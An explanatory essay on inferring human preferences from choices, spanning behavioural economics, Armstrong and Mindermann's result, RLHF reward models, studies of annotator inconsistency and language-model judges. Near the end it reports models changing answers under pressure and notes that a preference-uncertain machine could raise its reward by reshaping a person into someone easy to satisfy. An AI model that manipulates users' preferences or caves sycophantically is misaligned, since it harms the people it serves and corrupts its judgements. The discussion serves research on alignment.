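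Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a wider project in behavioural economics, in which many economists treat departures from the standard theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach pictures each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that the inner agent is an assumption rather than a finding of psychology.

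Even if the student reasoned perfectly and ignored her social security number, she would still need a price for the wine, and good reasoning doesn't supply one.

Bernheim and Rangel say that their rule respects choices directly and needs no "true" objectives behind them. Thoma (2021) argues that their approach can survive the objection if economists rethink why they defer to people's choices. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends reconstructed preferences by appealing to the coherence of a person's attitudes rather than to how an inner agent would reason. But more than one set of preferences can be coherent. The student would be coherent whether she valued the wine and the rare bottle at $10 and $15 or at $25 and $40. Sugden maintains in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that most of this work still relies on the inner agent.

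The objection is weak against the rule that keeps only unanimous choices, but much stronger against discarding choices in which the person made no factual error. An economist has no good reason to discard the student's high bids and keep her low ones.

### Likes tea, or hates it and is always wrong

Programmers face an extreme version of this problem when they try to build a machine that learns what people want by watching them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide any explanation of behaviour into what the person wants and how she turns her wants into actions, but the machine observes only the actions.

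Suppose a woman always takes tea when a café has it, and prefers coffee to water when it doesn't. Here are three explanations, with her utility for each drink:

| Explanation | Tea | Coffee | Water | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | 2 | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest utility |
| Always wrong, dislikes tea | −2 | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest utility |
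| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes tea if there is any, then coffee, then water |

All three explanations predict the same order in every café, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Asking her won't either, because answering is also an action, and if she always acts wrongly, she will also answer wrongly and say that she likes tea. But the explanations call for very different treatment, since a machine that accepted the second would try to help her by keeping tea from her.

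Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. The second row of the table is the first row with the signs reversed in two places, so the programs for the two rows are almost equally long. Reversing the signs in any other explanation, however detailed, also gives a program of almost the same length.

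The empty explanation in the last row may even be simpler than a sensible one. A few extra lines can turn any program that correctly predicts what she does, including one with a sensible account of her tastes and biases, into a program that lists her habits and sets all her utilities to zero. The empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. A sensible explanation must also include numbers that her behaviour alone doesn't determine, such as how far each anchor moves her and what she would have paid without it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes sensible explanations longer, but they don't prove it. The comparison also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

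Nobody believes that the woman hates tea, because we assume that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption. People often agree about what others want and when those people are being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions. The result means that some of the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour, but it doesn't make inference hopeless.

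That assumption is not enough to infer preferences from experiments in which people contradict themselves. Suppose a student bids $28 for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number, and would have bid $9 after a low one. She may value the wine at $9 and have bid more because of the high number, or she may value it at $28 and be liable to bid less after a low one. She is fairly good at getting what she wants in either case, so we can't use the assumption to determine which value is hers.

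### Models of error and other data

The simplest added assumption is that people choose by the logit rule, so that their mistakes are random and mostly small. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. An employee who wants to save but puts off the paperwork every month will look like someone who doesn't want to save. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed this by building particular biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimating the biases and the preferences together. The estimates depend on including the right biases. Loss aversion is an obvious candidate, but its measured strength varies with the question people are asked.

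Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, but he is betting as if his were better, and she decides to call. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she based her estimate of who would win on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. If she is human, we would first need to know what the signals in her brain represent, and the usual way of finding out already assumes that people tend to choose what they value.

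Response times are easier to collect, and unlike the choice alone, they indicate how strongly a person prefers what she chose. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple kind of AI model can fail to learn a new person's preferences from her choices alone, even with unlimited examples. When they added response times, the model could learn her preferences. The proof of failure covers only that simple model. Timing also wouldn't expose the woman who hates tea, because someone who reliably picks the worst option could do so as quickly as someone who picks the best.

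### How chatbots learn from comparisons

Developers of chatbots infer preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these picks. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952:

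P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the logit rule with s equal to 1. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, annotators should pick the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time.

The formula gives each answer one score, which can't depend on how the instructions are worded, whether the annotator is choosing or rating, or which other answer is on the screen. It therefore assumes description invariance, procedure invariance and no context effects. It treats any inconsistency as random error, and if everyone's picks go into one reward model, it treats disagreement between people as error too.

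In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Lambert points out that the axioms of expected utility theory are the usual justification for a single score, but that essentially none of them hold for annotators. Comparing two finished answers requires only some of those axioms. But developers train the chatbot to maximize its average score, and averaging makes sense only if the sizes of the scores are meaningful, not just their order. Lambert also shows how much the comparison format varies. Annotators for early versions of the chatbot Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one answer, while visitors to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena could declare a tie.

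### Ratings without opinions

Forcing people to pick is risky if some of them have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question asked months apart were barely related. He concluded that many of them had answered without having a view. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for them in two sets of ratings used in AI research. In one, called PRISM, people had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, sometimes the same answer more than once. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause:

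| Likely cause | Cases | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 points |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 points |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 points |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these conflicts, not of all ratings, because the researchers left out repeats on which people had roughly agreed with themselves. They counted a conflict as a non-attitude if the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about, like the greeting, and as a constructed preference if there were several reasonable ways to judge it. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. We therefore can't use the table to test whether people are more likely to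 lack opinions about greetings, since the researchers assumed this when they sorted the conflicts.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Some prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases the same person's ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a very similar request.

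These inconsistencies didn't average out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, though removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. The consistent annotators are also not necessarily the ones to trust. Someone who gives nearly every dangerous prompt 100 will look consistent partly because she has no room to go higher.

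Ghafouri and colleagues still expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They chose these datasets because larger ones rarely ask anyone the same question twice, and they don't know how common the problem is elsewhere or whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better chatbot. Carelessness could also explain the conflicts, but they report that the conflicts persisted among people who passed attention checks.

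### Changing answers and swapped answers

People sometimes change their answers because they have changed their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as each patient's number of children and past drinking. They repeated six of the pairs twice in every session, and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided.

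Random error and partial preferences would both produce that pattern. But Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Someone may start ignoring past drinking because she has decided, after reflection, that it shouldn't count, or merely because she is tired of reading about it. Her choices look the same either way, but a machine should learn her new view in the first case and keep her old one in the second.

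*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, they were shown the rejected answer on the next page, told they had selected it, and asked why it was better. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of the swaps, they praised something found only in the rejected answer, but in about 35% their reasons matched the answer they had really chosen, so the original preference had left some trace. Most of the other explanations were vague praise that would have fitted either answer.

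People who didn't notice the swap may still have had a preference when they chose. They could see only one answer on the second page, and may have forgotten the other or not wanted to complain. Ordinary annotation software also records the choice before anyone could swap it. The experiment is better evidence that an annotator's written reasons are a poor check on her choices.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by reversing some of the choices used to train them. Reversing 10% of the choices at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would easily miss. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage. If people are least consistent about close comparisons, as they were with the kidney patients, their inconsistent choices would probably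 produce the more damaging kind of wrong label.

### Replacing the annotators with machines

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers, but models can be inconsistent in similar ways. In a 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 chose between the P-bet and the $-bet in 28 pairs and, in separate sessions, set selling prices for the bets.

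| Reasoning setting | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% |
| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% |

The models show the same asymmetry as people, and random variation between sessions can't explain most of it. At the highest setting, choices and prices conflicted 30.7% of the time, and they would have conflicted at least 27.1% of the time no matter how one paired them. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one bet was better in every respect. The cause may be the same as in people, or the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. More reasoning reduced the conflict, so newer models may do better.

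Models also change their answers under pressure. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers and then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But when Wu said that the rejected answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91% of the time.

### What to learn instead

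One response is to ask better questions. Developers could repeat some comparisons, vary the wording and order, and let annotators say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated questions would help, though nobody knows how many would be enough. Wu also suggests making annotators state their criteria before they choose. That may produce steadier answers, but writing down reasons first may lead people to construct a different preference instead of reporting the one they had.

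Developers could also have the reward model predict a range of judgements rather than a single score. This preserves disagreement but doesn't explain it. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators pick a blunt answer over a tactful one. Perhaps 60 people firmly want bluntness and 40 firmly want tact. The remedy might then be to learn what each user wants, as Gârbacea (2026) proposes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Or perhaps nobody has a settled view, and each annotator would pick the blunt answer six times in ten. A personal model would then memorize whatever each annotator happened to say. Both cases produce the same 60%, and only asking the same people again can distinguish them.

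A stricter approach is to learn only from preferences that stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded, much as Bernheim and Rangel keep only the choices that agree. But this excludes many judgments on contested questions of value, where people are least consistent and a chatbot most needs guidance. It can also underrepresent some views, since the consistent annotators in PluriHarms had different opinions from the rest. Even consistent annotators may be judging different things, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

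All three proposals treat preferences as something to measure, but a chatbot can also change them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences may achieve a higher expected reward by turning her into someone who is easy to satisfy. Partly for such reasons, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argued in 2024 for giving preferences a smaller role. They proposed that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A doctor, for example, has a duty to explain the risks of a treatment clearly, whichever wording patients rate more highly.

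People would still have to agree on the standards, and their views about the standards may depend on wording as much as their views about chatbot answers do. Negotiation at least requires them to give reasons that others can challenge. A hospital could publish a rule on whether past drinking counts against a kidney patient, explain it, and revise it when someone finds a good objection. The rule would give the same answer to the same case on different days, while many of Keswani's participants changed their answers. But a committee can write a consistent rule that hardly anyone wants, so the hospital would still have to ask people what they think of it.
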